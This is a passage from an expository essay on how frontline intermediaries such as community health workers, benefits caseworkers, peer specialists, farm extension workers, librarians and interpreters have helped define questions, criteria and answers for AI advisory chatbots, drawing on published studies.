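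Sorting questions takes less time than writing them. The George Institute for Global Health and the University of Oxford sorted questions while developing SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot that helps ASHAs answer questions about pregnancy. The team had noticed that ChatGPT could generate any number of plausible user questions from a medical guideline, and decided to find out what women really ask.

According to the George Institute's *AI for Community Health Workers in India*, researchers wrote 130 questions on topics from earlier focus groups and gave them to 16 ASHAs in groups of four. (The institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype* gives the number of questions as 120.) Each group discussed every question and placed it in one of three piles: often asked, sometimes asked, or never asked. The ASHAs also mentioned questions they found difficult to answer, and the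 team ended up with nearly 200 questions.

This is a sensible way to learn what health workers know, because recognising a question that women ask all the time is much easier than listing such questions from memory. The researchers can also use the "never asked" pile to see where they guessed wrong. But each group reached a unanimous decision, so 16 women gave the researchers only four opinions on each card, and one experienced ASHA could persuade the other three to accept her mistake. The George Institute could check the piles against the questions that ASHAs later put to the chatbot, but neither account describes such a check.

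Doctors then validated the questions and helped to write suitable answers. *Transforming Healthcare Education*, posted by Al Ghadban, Lu and colleagues in 2023, describes an early round with 180 questions. Twelve community medicine clinicians and two obstetricians rated answers from the chatbot, which ran on the now long-outdated GPT-4. All the clinicians who rated a given answer agreed that it was at least partly accurate for 141 questions, but they all found it complete enough for only 49, so the questions were good at exposing gaps in the chatbot's answers. The clinicians also wrote their own ideal answers, which the team planned to combine into a gold standard.

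The ASHAs helped decide what the chatbot should be able to answer, and clinicians decided what a correct answer was. This division is easy to miss in a short description. Al Ghadban and colleagues describe the 130 questions as "collected through community engagement with ASHAs", but according to the George Institute, the researchers wrote the questions and the ASHAs sorted them.

The ASHAs did correct one of the team's assumptions completely. The first version of the chatbot was designed for typed questions. When the researchers asked an ASHA to type one, she looked puzzled, and another said she never typed anything on her phone. The ASHAs used voice messages and dictation, so the team added voice input and a function that reads answers aloud. Here the ASHAs were reporting their own phone habits, so they didn't have to judge for anyone else.

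### Questions that workers keep to themselves

Health workers may not want to ask some questions in front of colleagues. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs that they built with Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation in Rajasthan that was also one of the five groups consulted for Samiksha. The chatbot used GPT-4 with government guidelines and ASHA handbooks. The researchers tried it for 107 days in 2024 with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs.

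Several ASHAs told the chatbot things they wouldn't tell a supervisor. One had confused two babies in a chaotic crowd and given each the vaccine meant for the other. She asked the chatbot what to do, and it told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month. Another asked about vaginal discharge and itching, which she couldn't discuss openly with a male doctor. Others had questions they thought were too simple, and supervisors had scolded some of them for not knowing the basics. Older ASHAs were embarrassed to ask younger supervisors.

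ASHAs had reason to fear being judged, as one supervisor complained about "silly questions" from ASHAs with years of experience. A developer who asked supervisors what ASHAs need to know would therefore get a list without the most basic and most embarrassing questions. A group exercise like pile sorting may miss some of them too.

Some ASHAs didn't trust the chatbot with sensitive questions. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was replying. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that someone would trace the question to her and that the family of the woman involved would suffer. Only 72 of the 5,609 questions in the Rwandan collection were about gender-based violence. The subject may seldom come up, but the workers may also have held back, because they were recording their voices for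 a project whose organisers had found them through the head of the national community health programme. We therefore can't treat the number of questions on such a subject as a measure of need.

Usage logs can also give developers a distorted picture of what health workers need. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, but 1,040 of them were taps on related questions that the chatbot had suggested. One woman sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total, and two sent none. The suggestions helped ASHAs who found it hard to phrase a follow-up, and some learned new medical terms from them. But the logs mostly record the chatbot's own suggestions and one woman's messages.

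### When supervisors had to supply the answers

The ASHABot team also tried having intermediaries write answers. When the chatbot couldn't find an answer in its documents, it replied "I don't know" and forwarded the question to several supervisors. If at least three of them agreed on an answer, the chatbot sent it to the ASHA, and the researchers could add it to the documents after a doctor approved it.

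This design hardly worked in practice, though it is attractive on paper because the supervisors know the district and the chatbot would improve with every answer. The chatbot couldn't answer 264 medical questions and sent the supervisors 6,915 requests for help. They agreed to look at a question 1,491 times and sent 788 messages, but reached agreement on only 19 questions. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHA had usually found out some other way.

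Ramjee and colleagues interviewed ten of the supervisors. Most saw no reward for answering questions, which added another online task to a full day. Some were also afraid of leaving a record of what they didn't know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, and most preferred ignoring a question to admitting ignorance. A supervisor who doesn't reply may be busy or may not know the answer, and a developer who counts only the replies will hear mainly from supervisors who feel sure.

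Some questions also lacked the context needed to answer them responsibly. One supervisor wouldn't say how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because it depends on the pregnancy and a wrong answer could do harm. The system gave her no way to ask the ASHA for more details. Other supervisors couldn't tell whether a question about a dose concerned the mother or the baby. The supervisors preferred to handle such questions in person.

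The supervisors also never found out whether their answers were right. The chatbot thanked them for every answer, including wrong ones and "I do not know". They asked for corrections, or at least to see what the others had written. Kahneman and Klein would expect them to learn very little without such feedback, which would have been easy to provide.

A health worker and her supervisor can agree and both be wrong. The most active ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She checked with her supervisor, who agreed with her, so she kept her belief. Ramjee and colleagues considered the chatbot's answer correct, which makes the ASHA and her supervisor's error a shared bias in the terms of the error formula.

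### Health workers' answers in Lagos

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) tested frontline workers' answers more systematically. The study used 15 common questions from conversations between women and health coaches at an event in Lagos. The questions covered pregnancy, newborn babies, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Twelve doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers answered each question twice, once with their usual resources and once with help from ChatGPT-3.5, producing 1,080 answers.

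Three physicians and a nurse rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, community health workers had a median score of 3 for completeness, empathy and contextualisation (how well an answer fits local circumstances), while doctors had a median of 4 for all three and nurses had a median of 4 for contextualisation.

This is some evidence against the view that community workers understand people's circumstances best, but they may know the circumstances and not write them down. A worker who answers "go to the clinic" may know which clinic is open on a Tuesday. The raters were also clinicians, who may recognise context when another clinician describes it in familiar terms. Still, a developer who used these workers' written answers as examples for a model would have started with material that this panel considered weaker than the doctors'.

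With help from ChatGPT-3.5, the community workers' median scores rose to 4 on all three criteria, the same as the doctors'. Each worker answered the same questions twice, so some of the gain could have come from practice. ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a current one would probably help more.

Unlike the other teams, Moosa and colleagues then asked potential patients as well. Eight members of a Nigerian digital health service compared 128 pairs of answers, one written with ChatGPT and one without. They found the ChatGPT-assisted answer more trustworthy in 60% of comparisons, and more caring and easier to understand in 58%. Only the result for trust was statistically significant. The preference was much stronger for community health workers' answers (70% for trust, 75% for caring and 72% for ease of understanding) than for nurses' answers, where it was barely more than half on all three.

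The clinicians and the potential patients both preferred the assisted answers overall, and both saw the largest improvement among community workers. This agreement is mildly reassuring for a developer who can afford only one panel. However, the assisted answers were longer, at about 120 words against 75, and scored well into university level on a standard readability formula. The eight potential patients still found them easier to understand, perhaps because six of them had a bachelor's degree. Many women who rely on a community health worker don't have a degree, and they might well prefer the shorter answers.

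### Who scored the answers

By the time someone scored the answers, the frontline workers had usually left the process:

| Project | Questions came from | Criteria came from | Answers came from | Scores came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha (first version) | Data workers, on topics from civil-society groups | Civil-society groups, condensed by researchers | LLMs | Data workers and LLMs |
| Rwandan dataset | Community health workers | Researchers and local stakeholders | LLMs, doctors and nurses | Senior doctors |
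| SMARThealth GPT | Researchers and ASHAs | Researchers | An LLM, then clinicians | Clinicians |
| Lagos | Women, through health coaches | Researchers | Doctors, nurses and community workers, with and without an LLM | Clinicians and eight potential patients |
| ASHABot | ASHAs and the chatbot's suggestions | Researchers | An LLM and a few supervisors | Doctors, field workers and ASHAs |

ASHABot is the exception, and its scores were very generous. One answer in five came with a question about whether it had helped, and 96% of ASHAs' replies were "yes". Only one of the 18 ASHAs interviewed had noticed an answer that contradicted what she knew. Before the launch, Khushi Baby's field workers marked 290 of 299 test answers as accurate, not counting those where the chatbot said it didn't know. Two doctors who assessed other sets of answers gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. The answers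 and scales were different, so this only hints that the field workers were more lenient.

The survey of workers in Lagos also supports this. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. Community health workers averaged 1.5, nurses 2.3 and doctors 2.7. The doctors may have caught more mistakes or just been more attached to their own opinions, but workers who seldom disagree with a chatbot give its developer little information about what to correct.

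ASHAs had reasons to trust ASHABot that were unrelated to the quality of a particular answer. Its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one ASHA believed "whatever the government says is correct". ASHAs also used the chatbot's answers to persuade people. Two women were reluctant to have a contraceptive injection because they had heard it caused permanent infertility. Their ASHA showed them the chatbot's explanation that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. The ASHA was pleased with the answer. The women may have been too, but Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only health workers.

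## What do caseworkers, aid moderators, peer supporters and farm advisers add?

The ASHAs who used ASHABot rarely caught it making a mistake, but nobody had planted mistakes for them to find. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes for caseworkers in Los Angeles. Their experiment measured unusually clearly what those caseworkers don't know.

### Hard questions about food benefits

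The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helps low-income Americans buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants ask a caseworker at a nonprofit for help. These caseworkers explain the rules and help with forms, but they don't decide who gets the benefit. They often deal with a dozen or more programs, so they can't easily become experts in any one.

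In 2025, researchers had 125 caseworkers each answer 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and asked them not to look anything up. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for a client over 60 who receives Social Security, but no for a younger adult without a disability.

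The 31 caseworkers who worked unaided got 49% of their answers right. Guessing would have given 20 to 25%.

That doesn't mean caseworkers give wrong advice half the time, because Gosciak and colleagues based the topics on mistakes made by government eligibility workers, who have more training on SNAP and fewer programs to learn. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their everyday work, where they can also check a manual. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and two auditors who had checked SNAP cases for state governments confirmed each answer. The ground truth therefore came from domain experts, and the experiment measured how well caseworkers matched it.

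No clients took the test, but they would probably have done worse. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP thought they weren't.

Two findings fit poorly with the usual case for intermediaries. Caseworkers with more years of experience did only slightly better, perhaps because a caseworker who explains a rule wrongly may never hear why the application failed. Caseworkers also did worse on questions where the answer depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about medical travel, even though applying a general rule to a particular person is supposed to be an intermediary's strength. But each test had only four such questions, and they may just have been harder.

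### Right and wrong suggestions

The other 94 caseworkers saw a suggested answer with every question. Each suggestion appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 out of 45.

Caseworkers who saw the worst suggestions (53 to 73% accurate) scored 57%. Those who saw the best (96 to 100% accurate) scored 76%, 27 points higher than the unaided group, but they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion.

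To see what a single wrong suggestion did, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that had appeared with one:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All (35) | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without help. Accuracy on those questions fell by closer to three fifths, although Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall as about two thirds. The result is based on only four questions.

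We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often caseworkers followed a suggestion. Suppose a caseworker has a chance a of being right unaided, follows the suggestion with chance f, and otherwise gives her own answer. Her chance of being right is then

correct suggestion: f + (1 − f)a

wrong suggestion: (1 − f)a

Across all 35 questions, a is 0.38. The results imply that f was about 0.56 for correct suggestions and 0.51 for wrong ones, so caseworkers followed wrong suggestions nearly as often as right ones. This assumes that they were no less likely to follow a suggestion when they knew the answer, which can't be quite true. Their impressions were no better, with a correlation of 0.04 between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it was.

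Now suppose a developer treats a caseworker's acceptance of an answer as a sign that the answer is correct. If 85% of the chatbot's answers are right to begin with, the share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.85 × 0.56) / (0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.51) ≈ 0.86

The developer would have learned almost nothing. Caseworkers might do much better if someone asked them to look for errors and gave them the manual. In the experiment, they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, and 37% failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

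Asking workers whether they like a tool has a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. The users were eight adjudicators, who decide claims and so are officials more than intermediaries. All eight found the tool useful, but agency reviewers who compared questionnaires without knowing which had involved the AI saw no overall improvement.

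In the survey, two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two had written with it. Two people is a very small sample, but asking caseworkers "did it show you something you had missed?" may be more informative than asking "was it useful?"

### What caseworkers need to check an answer

The experiment grew out of a real chatbot for caseworkers built by Nava, a company that works on public services. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. The 40% accuracy gain that Chen and colleagues highlight seems to be the experiment's average improvement,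 from 49% to 70%, in relative terms.

According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), caseworkers in the pilot used the chatbot to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. They wanted a "last updated" date on every answer because they were afraid of passing on old rules. They also wanted local information that the chatbot lacked, such as nearby shelters. Some didn't open the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer, which is risky if their clients' questions are like the experiment's.

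Caseworkers also told Nava PBC that they would trust an answer more if they could see the exact source text rather than just a link to a long document. So the chatbot gives a short answer, then quotes the official rules. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that the language model only picks the paragraphs and ordinary software copies the words, so the model can't invent a quotation. Caseworkers can also comment under an answer, for example to say that a policy is out of date.

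These are good specifications. The caseworkers couldn't reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, but they knew what they would need in order to check. An AI engineer might not have guessed that a link to a 300-page manual is useless while a client is sitting in the office. It isn't clear yet whether the quotations make caseworkers more accurate. Gosciak and colleagues, who are studying this, note that citations can increase people's trust in an answer, which would do harm if nobody reads the cited text.

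An answer that suits a caseworker may also be too hard for a client to read. The pilot chatbot's answers needed a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, but a caseworker can put them into simpler words. Jo and colleagues built a chatbot for applicants, and a state policy manager and a nonprofit director advised them to aim for a 5th-grade level.

### From moderators' rules to chatbot criteria

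Knowing the rules is only part of helping someone get food benefits. Jo and colleagues also cite a finding that 27% of people who probably qualified but hadn't applied gave stigma as a reason. A chatbot could explain every rule correctly and still make such a person feel ashamed to apply. Intermediaries may have more to offer on how to treat people when answering them.

Signpost, a project of the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, gives people caught up in crises information online, and human moderators answer their messages. When its staff built a chatbot, they looked at the measures that companies use for customer service and rejected them as designed for efficiency and paying customers. Signpost AI based its criteria mainly on the moderators' own rules instead. It wants answers to be:

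- *Trauma-informed*: the chatbot matches the person's tone and includes some psychological first aid, meaning brief supportive language for someone in distress.
- *Client-centred*: the answer is in simple language, deals with the person's most pressing concern and doesn't read like a pasted reply.
- *Safe*: the chatbot protects confidentiality, avoids opinions, stereotypes and politics, and refers serious cases to an expert.
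- *Clear about limits*: the chatbot doesn't overstate what it, or an organisation it recommends, can do for the person, and it doesn't give orders.

The first three came from the moderators' guidebook. Protection officers, whose job is to keep clients from harm, prompted the fourth after they saw chatbots telling people what to do in an authoritative tone. They preferred wording such as "would be a good first step", presumably because "Report this to the police" could be dangerous advice for a user who knows she has no residence papers but hasn't told the chatbot.

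The moderators may never have needed a written rule against bossing people about. The protection officers noticed the problem because they were looking at real output, which is the advantage of the back-and-forth that von Hippel's theory recommends.

Accuracy is not one of the four criteria. Signpost AI considered it, along with speed and client satisfaction, but decided that the four already covered some of these factors. I doubt they cover accuracy, because an answer could be kind, simple, discreet and modest and still send a family to an office that closed last year. Given the caseworker experiment, it seems sensible to let moderators judge an answer's manner and have someone else check its facts.

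The criteria also need interpretation. One of Signpost AI's own examples of trauma-informed language begins "Don't hesitate to reach out", which is grammatically an order. A human moderator will see that it isn't bossy, but an LLM judge that applies the rule literally might not.

Signpost AI developed the criteria with its own staff and does not describe asking users about them. Some users, such as a father who has just crossed a border with two children, may prefer a plain instruction to "you could consider contacting".

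### Peer specialists and the people they support

For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops in New Jersey with people on both sides, 16 peer specialists and 10 service users. Peer specialists have lived with mental health conditions or addiction themselves and now support service users. The two groups met separately so that people could speak freely, and both saw the same comic strips showing how an AI system might recommend services during a session.

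This comes closer to a comparison than anything Nava or Signpost did, but Peng and colleagues looked for shared themes and did not count how many people in each group held each view. The differences below come from individual remarks. They also found the service users through peer specialists, so people who had fallen out with their peer specialist are probably missing.

Both groups expected AI answers to be too generic. One service user said that real life has "a lot of gray lines", and another worried about a system that collects bits and pieces about people and puts them in a category. The peers gave the most concrete examples of bad advice:

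- recommending a service in another town when no bus goes there
- telling someone to get eight hours' sleep when they don't know where they will sleep tonight
- asking about physical health when someone isn't sure of eating tomorrow

A developer could turn each of these into a test question almost word for word. Both groups also liked plain, gentle wording, worried about who would see personal information, and feared that workers would come to depend on the computer.

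The service users' hopes were mostly practical. They wanted a short list instead of Google's "too many choices", and instructions on which identity documents to take to which office. One wanted help when nobody at Social Security answers the phone, and also liked the idea that an AI, which has no feelings, could step in when a peer specialist needed a short break.

The peers said much more about language and the relationship. They objected to "patient", "compliance" and other clinical words, and wanted phrases that don't define people by a diagnosis. Several feared that a peer would type when they should be listening, or would just repeat what the AI said. One wanted to use the AI only between sessions. These worries may well reflect what helps people recover, but they are also about the peers' own profession, and one peer said outright that technology might replace them.

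Peers and service users differed most clearly over records. One peer imagined an assistant that would read all the notes about a person before the first meeting. One service user wanted their information to stay with their own center or peer specialist and not be shared with other peer specialists, and another was uneasy about information being stored for more than a year. Peers also cared about privacy and suggested replacing names with initials or numbers. Still, a developer who consulted only peers might build a fuller record than some service users would accept. Peers also knew that clients didn't tell them everything, and one said of those with felony convictions, "they're not gonna tell me that."

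For a crisis, such as when someone is thinking about suicide, one peer described the order in which a response should proceed:

1. Ask whether the person is safe.
2. Acknowledge what they are feeling.
3. Find out whether the risk is active or passive (roughly, whether they intend to act on it).
4. Only then start solving the problem.

The same peer warned against systems that call the police automatically to avoid liability, because the police can make the situation more dangerous for the person who asked for help. The peer preferred mobile crisis teams that include a peer, a clinician and a psychiatrist.

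This specification is unusually easy to turn into a rubric. The rubric could give points for asking about safety and take points away for opening with a list of hotlines, and two scorers would probably agree on the result. But the specification comes from a single peer, whom Peng and colleagues quote more than anyone else. They don't report what the service users thought of the order, and a psychiatrist might want an exception for emergencies that need an ambulance immediately. Before using it, a developer should at least show people who have been through a crisis one reply that asks about safety first and another that opens with hotlines, and ask which would have helped.

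### Facts and tone in farm advice

In farming, the intermediaries are extension workers, who visit farmers and pass on advice from research institutes and government. The domain experts are agronomists. Accounts of farm chatbots often mention both, and telling what each group did takes some care.

The nonprofit Digital Green runs FarmerChat, a chatbot for small-scale farmers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model lists the relevant facts and a second turns the list into a friendly message with safety precautions.

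To train the first model, reviewers corrected chatbot answers to farmers' real questions. An LLM then split the 11,966 corrected answers into 110,723 separate facts, such as how many kilograms of urea to spread per hectare of rice and how many days after transplanting. GPT-4o Mini, an older model, included 26% of the reviewers' facts in its answers before training and 50% after. The trained model also added more facts that the reviewers hadn't included, and the share of its facts that matched theirs fell from 64% to 53%. Singh and colleagues accept this trade because they think leaving out a dose or a safety warning is worse than adding something slightly imprecise.

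The four reviewers were a mix of extension officers, agronomists from non-governmental organisations, and people who train farmers. So intermediaries helped define a correct answer here, unlike the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment. We can't tell what they contributed, because Singh and colleagues don't separate the reviewers by background. The reviewers agreed on doses more than 90% of the time, but less often on questions such as whether to use organic or chemical methods, or when to act under local conditions. Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers, so Digital Green could check whether extension officers and agronomists tend to correct different things, although four reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion.

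Extension workers had less say over the tone of the finished messages. The reviewers rated tone when they corrected the original answers, but GPT-4o scored how conversational the final ones were, giving the best version 4.62 out of 5. An extension worker who talks to farmers in Bihar every day probably knows more about tone than about urea fertilizer. The Samiksha results are also a reason to be wary when an LLM judge gives Indian answers high marks. In a separate blind test, four agronomists preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 203 of 308 comparisons. They judged overall quality, including clarity, but no farmers took part.

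Agronomists also judged answers in the AIEP initiative, which developed five AI advisory services in Kenya and Bihar with Gates Foundation funding. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report that agronomists helped compile 114 questions, some of their own choosing and some from nearly 29,000 that users had asked. They wrote reference answers and rated several LLMs' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. All the models got high ratings, with no statistically significant differences between them.

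The models may have been about equally good, or 114 questions may have been too few or too easy to show a difference. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write difficult questions with one right answer, because the answer depends so much on what grew in the field last year, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used, and what she can afford.

A survey of more than 800 farmers who used the services gives a different view. Most were satisfied, but a third said the information wasn't easy to understand. Half of those who hadn't followed the advice said they couldn't get the supplies or didn't have the money. Farmers with less schooling had more trouble understanding the information, and the survey probably understates this problem because 30% of respondents had some higher education, a larger share than is typical among farmers.

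This doesn't prove the agronomists wrong, because they rated written English answers to a fixed set of questions, while many farmers heard a translated answer over the phone. But an agronomist can judge that "apply urea at 21 days" is clear and practical without knowing that the village shop has run out of urea, which an extension worker might know. Collis and colleagues discuss extension workers as a way to reach farmers but did not ask them to rate the answers.

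Asking extension workers what share of their farmers could follow each answer, and checking the estimates with a random sample of those farmers, would cost little. The estimates might be poor, because Kenya has less than one extension worker for every 1,000 farmers, so each worker will know some farmers well and most hardly at all.

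## What do librarians and interpreters count as help and harm?

Signpost built its chatbot criteria from rules that its moderators already followed. Librarians and medical interpreters have similar rules for their whole professions, and had argued about them for decades before anyone thought of applying them to AI. A professional code is a specification, much like OpenAI's Model Spec. The two professions disagree about some basic things, including when to keep a secret.

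### Access, privacy and neutrality

The American Library Association (ALA) adopted its code of ethics in 1939 and has amended it several times since. The version in ALA's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)* has eight principles. Librarians promise "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" and resist attempts to censor what the library holds. They keep private what people ask for, read and borrow, and don't let their personal beliefs interfere with anyone's access to information.

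The harms that librarians worry about in this code come from withholding information or revealing who wanted it, and none of the eight principles mentions harm that a reader might do with a book. ALA's *Privacy* explains that people who fear being watched lose the freedom to explore ideas. The ASHA who deleted her question about menstruation because she thought a man was replying is an example.

Neutrality is the most disputed of these commitments. According to ALA (2021), the association's council unanimously added a ninth principle, under which librarians work to dismantle biases and advance racial and social justice, including through advocacy. It isn't obvious how a librarian should do that while keeping her convictions out of her work. Rosemary Du Mont traced this argument to the 1960s, when librarians disagreed over whether intellectual freedom required them to support civil rights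 or to stay neutral.

The code has been in use for a long time, but it has been tested less than that suggests. ALA does not enforce it, partly because it can't afford to investigate complaints. *Ethical Issues in Reference* cites one survey in which a third of respondents consciously applied the code at least once a month, and another in which 57% of library managers were at most somewhat familiar with it.

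### Asking librarians for something dangerous

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested what librarians did when a request sounded dangerous. According to *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003), he visited six public and seven academic libraries, made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian, and tried to come across as a questionable character. He asked for help making a bomb and asked whether it could blow up a suburban house. None of the librarians refused on ethical grounds.

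In a study published in 1989, Robert Dowd repeated an earlier study by asking reference librarians for material on preparing an illegal drug. Ball and Oppenheim (2005) report in *Attitudes of UK Librarians and Librarianship Students to Ethical Issues* that the responses varied but nobody refused outright.

A later test suggests that these librarians may have acted out of habit rather than a belief in open access. In *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Južnič, 2001), researchers posing as visitors asked Slovenian public librarians for material on suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses. The librarians weren't shocked and didn't seem to notice that the requests raised an ethical question. Južnič concluded that the tests had revealed a problem with service quality more than an ethical one. A developer who used such responses as examples of how to treat dangerous requests couldn't tell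 which were considered decisions and which were habits.

Hauptman's experiment started a long argument. In *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, Hauptman (1991) wrote that virtually nothing on library ethics had existed before the experiment. He accused the librarians of following professional ethics unthinkingly when they should have made a personal moral judgment. Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, thinks the conflict is instead between what a librarian owes the person asking and what she owes everyone else. If personal morality could override the duty to help, a librarian who disapproved of birth control could refuse to help someone find out about it.

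Other librarians defended giving out the information. John Swan, who debated Hauptman in print, replied that "reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing". Dorothy Broderick worried much more about decisions people make in ignorance than about informed ones.

Bunge's own rule falls between these positions. A librarian should consider how likely and how serious the harm is. A vague suspicion isn't enough reason to refuse, but she may refuse if she has "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the person means to injure someone. Whether Hauptman's visitor met that standard is debatable, since he looked shady and asked about blowing up a house but didn't say whose.

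This rule doesn't transfer neatly to an AI system. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who send a particular message intends to hurt someone. A librarian who hears the request once in her career can reasonably assume that the person in front of her is harmless. If a model receives the message a million times, answering everyone would help about 100 people who intend harm, while refusing everyone would turn away about 999,900 who don't. Bunge recommends that librarians test a decision by asking whether they would do the same in every similar case. A model comes close to actually doing this, so its developer has to choose a policy for all the senders together, and certainty about any one of them is the wrong threshold.

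### What librarians and the public would allow

In 2003, Ball and Oppenheim asked 100 UK librarians and 114 library students about a milder case, in which a violent-looking person asks for a book on fighting techniques and hints at using them on someone. Of the librarians, 76% opposed withholding the book and 12% supported it. The students were slightly more concerned about the possible victim, with 66% opposed to withholding the book and 20% in favor.

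The librarians were volunteers from two large mailing lists, and their answers may be more principled than their behaviour. Only 6% thought it acceptable to give some visitors special treatment, but one respondent couldn't believe that any librarian didn't fast-track requests from friends. Nearly half (48%) favoured internet filters, contrary to the UK professional body's position, so a developer who copies a professional code into a specification may get something different from what a panel of the profession's members would say.

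Librarians and the public can disagree sharply about harm. In a University of Illinois survey of 1,181 people, 10% of the public thought books describing how to commit suicide should be available to anyone, and 71% didn't want libraries to have them at all. Of the librarians in the sample, 66% thought anyone should be able to get them.

This compares an intermediary profession's judgment directly with the public's, but it doesn't show which was right. The public were saying what other people should be able to read, not reporting a need of their own. Librarians had professional reasons to favour access. What would help someone in despair depends partly on outcomes, and neither group has special knowledge of those.

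When the possible harm falls on the reader, librarians often prefer a warning to a refusal. Two thirds of the librarians in the UK survey would order a diet book that reviewers considered bad for the reader's health, and one librarian suggested telling readers that experts had reservations about it. Under that approach, the woman who wants to fast would get the information along with the physician's concerns, and make the decision herself.

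### How often are librarians right?

The code commits librarians to giving accurate answers, and researchers have tested whether they do. In the 1980s, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure used unobtrusive tests, in which someone posing as an ordinary visitor asks a question whose answer the researchers already know. One of their tests put a set of 15 questions to staff at 26 public and academic libraries. Tests like these led to the "55 percent rule", which is that reference staff answer only about 55% of such questions correctly. The unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles did only slightly worse on food benefits, even though the librarians could look up answers.

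The rule covers less of the job than its name suggests. The tests relied on factual and bibliographic questions, which make up a fairly small part of reference work in most libraries. Jo Bell Whitlatch argued that researchers should develop test questions representing every type of query and add measures other than the share of correct answers. If a share s of questions are of the tested kind, and librarians succeed with a share q of the rest, their overall success rate is

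0.55s + (1 − s)q

If the kinds of questions tested make up 20% of all questions, an invented figure, overall success could be anywhere between 11% and 91%, depending on the success rate for the other questions. Defenders of the tests pointed out that researchers who had used other methods found similar results. This gives some support to the 55% success rate on the tested kinds, but the rate for the others remains unknown unless those methods covered them.

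These results are a good reason not to use librarians' unchecked answers as ground truth. Librarians' rules for answering questions outside their expertise are more useful. Bunge advises them to rely on sources they can show, to be open about the limits of what they know, and to help people find medical or legal information without interpreting it for them. A librarian would therefore find the woman a hospital's guidance on fasting with low blood pressure, show her where it came from, and suggest that she ask a nurse, but wouldn't say whether it was safe for her to fast. An AI developer could adopt all of these rules, but the woman might reasonably feel that nobody had answered her question.

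### The interpreter's duties

Medical interpreters have a more restrictive job. *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US body, requires them to convey everything the patient and the clinician say, without adding or distorting anything. This includes insults. Interpreters are often tempted to soften them, but a patient's offensive language can be a symptom.

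Interpreters must also stay impartial. They don't take sides, give advice or decide which parts of a message matter. They may act as advocates when a patient's health, well-being or dignity is at risk, but only after careful thought and after less intrusive steps have failed. For example, if a doctor is about to prescribe a drug that the interpreter knows the patient is allergic to, the interpreter would first encourage the patient to mention the allergy, and would speak up herself only if that didn't work.

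Anyone who wants to base an AI specification on intermediaries' views can learn from how the council wrote its code. A committee compared ten existing codes, wrote a draft, and took it to focus groups of working interpreters in nine places. The first draft had no principle on advocacy, and the committee added one because interpreters asked for guidance. Some felt pushed into advocacy, and others felt that the fear of it stopped them from doing useful things.

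The committee then sent out about 2,500 surveys and got 500 back. The interpreters agreed strongly on the principles but disagreed about the commentary explaining how to apply them, so the committee published the principles without it and discussed the difficult cases in a separate document. The same could easily happen with AI. A panel of health workers might all endorse "respect the family's customs" and then split over what a chatbot should tell a woman whose mother-in-law wants her to fast. So agreement on a principle is weak evidence that a developer has a usable specification.

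The committee also asked some clinicians and medical ethicists to comment. Its account of the process doesn't mention asking patients.

### Conduit or participant?

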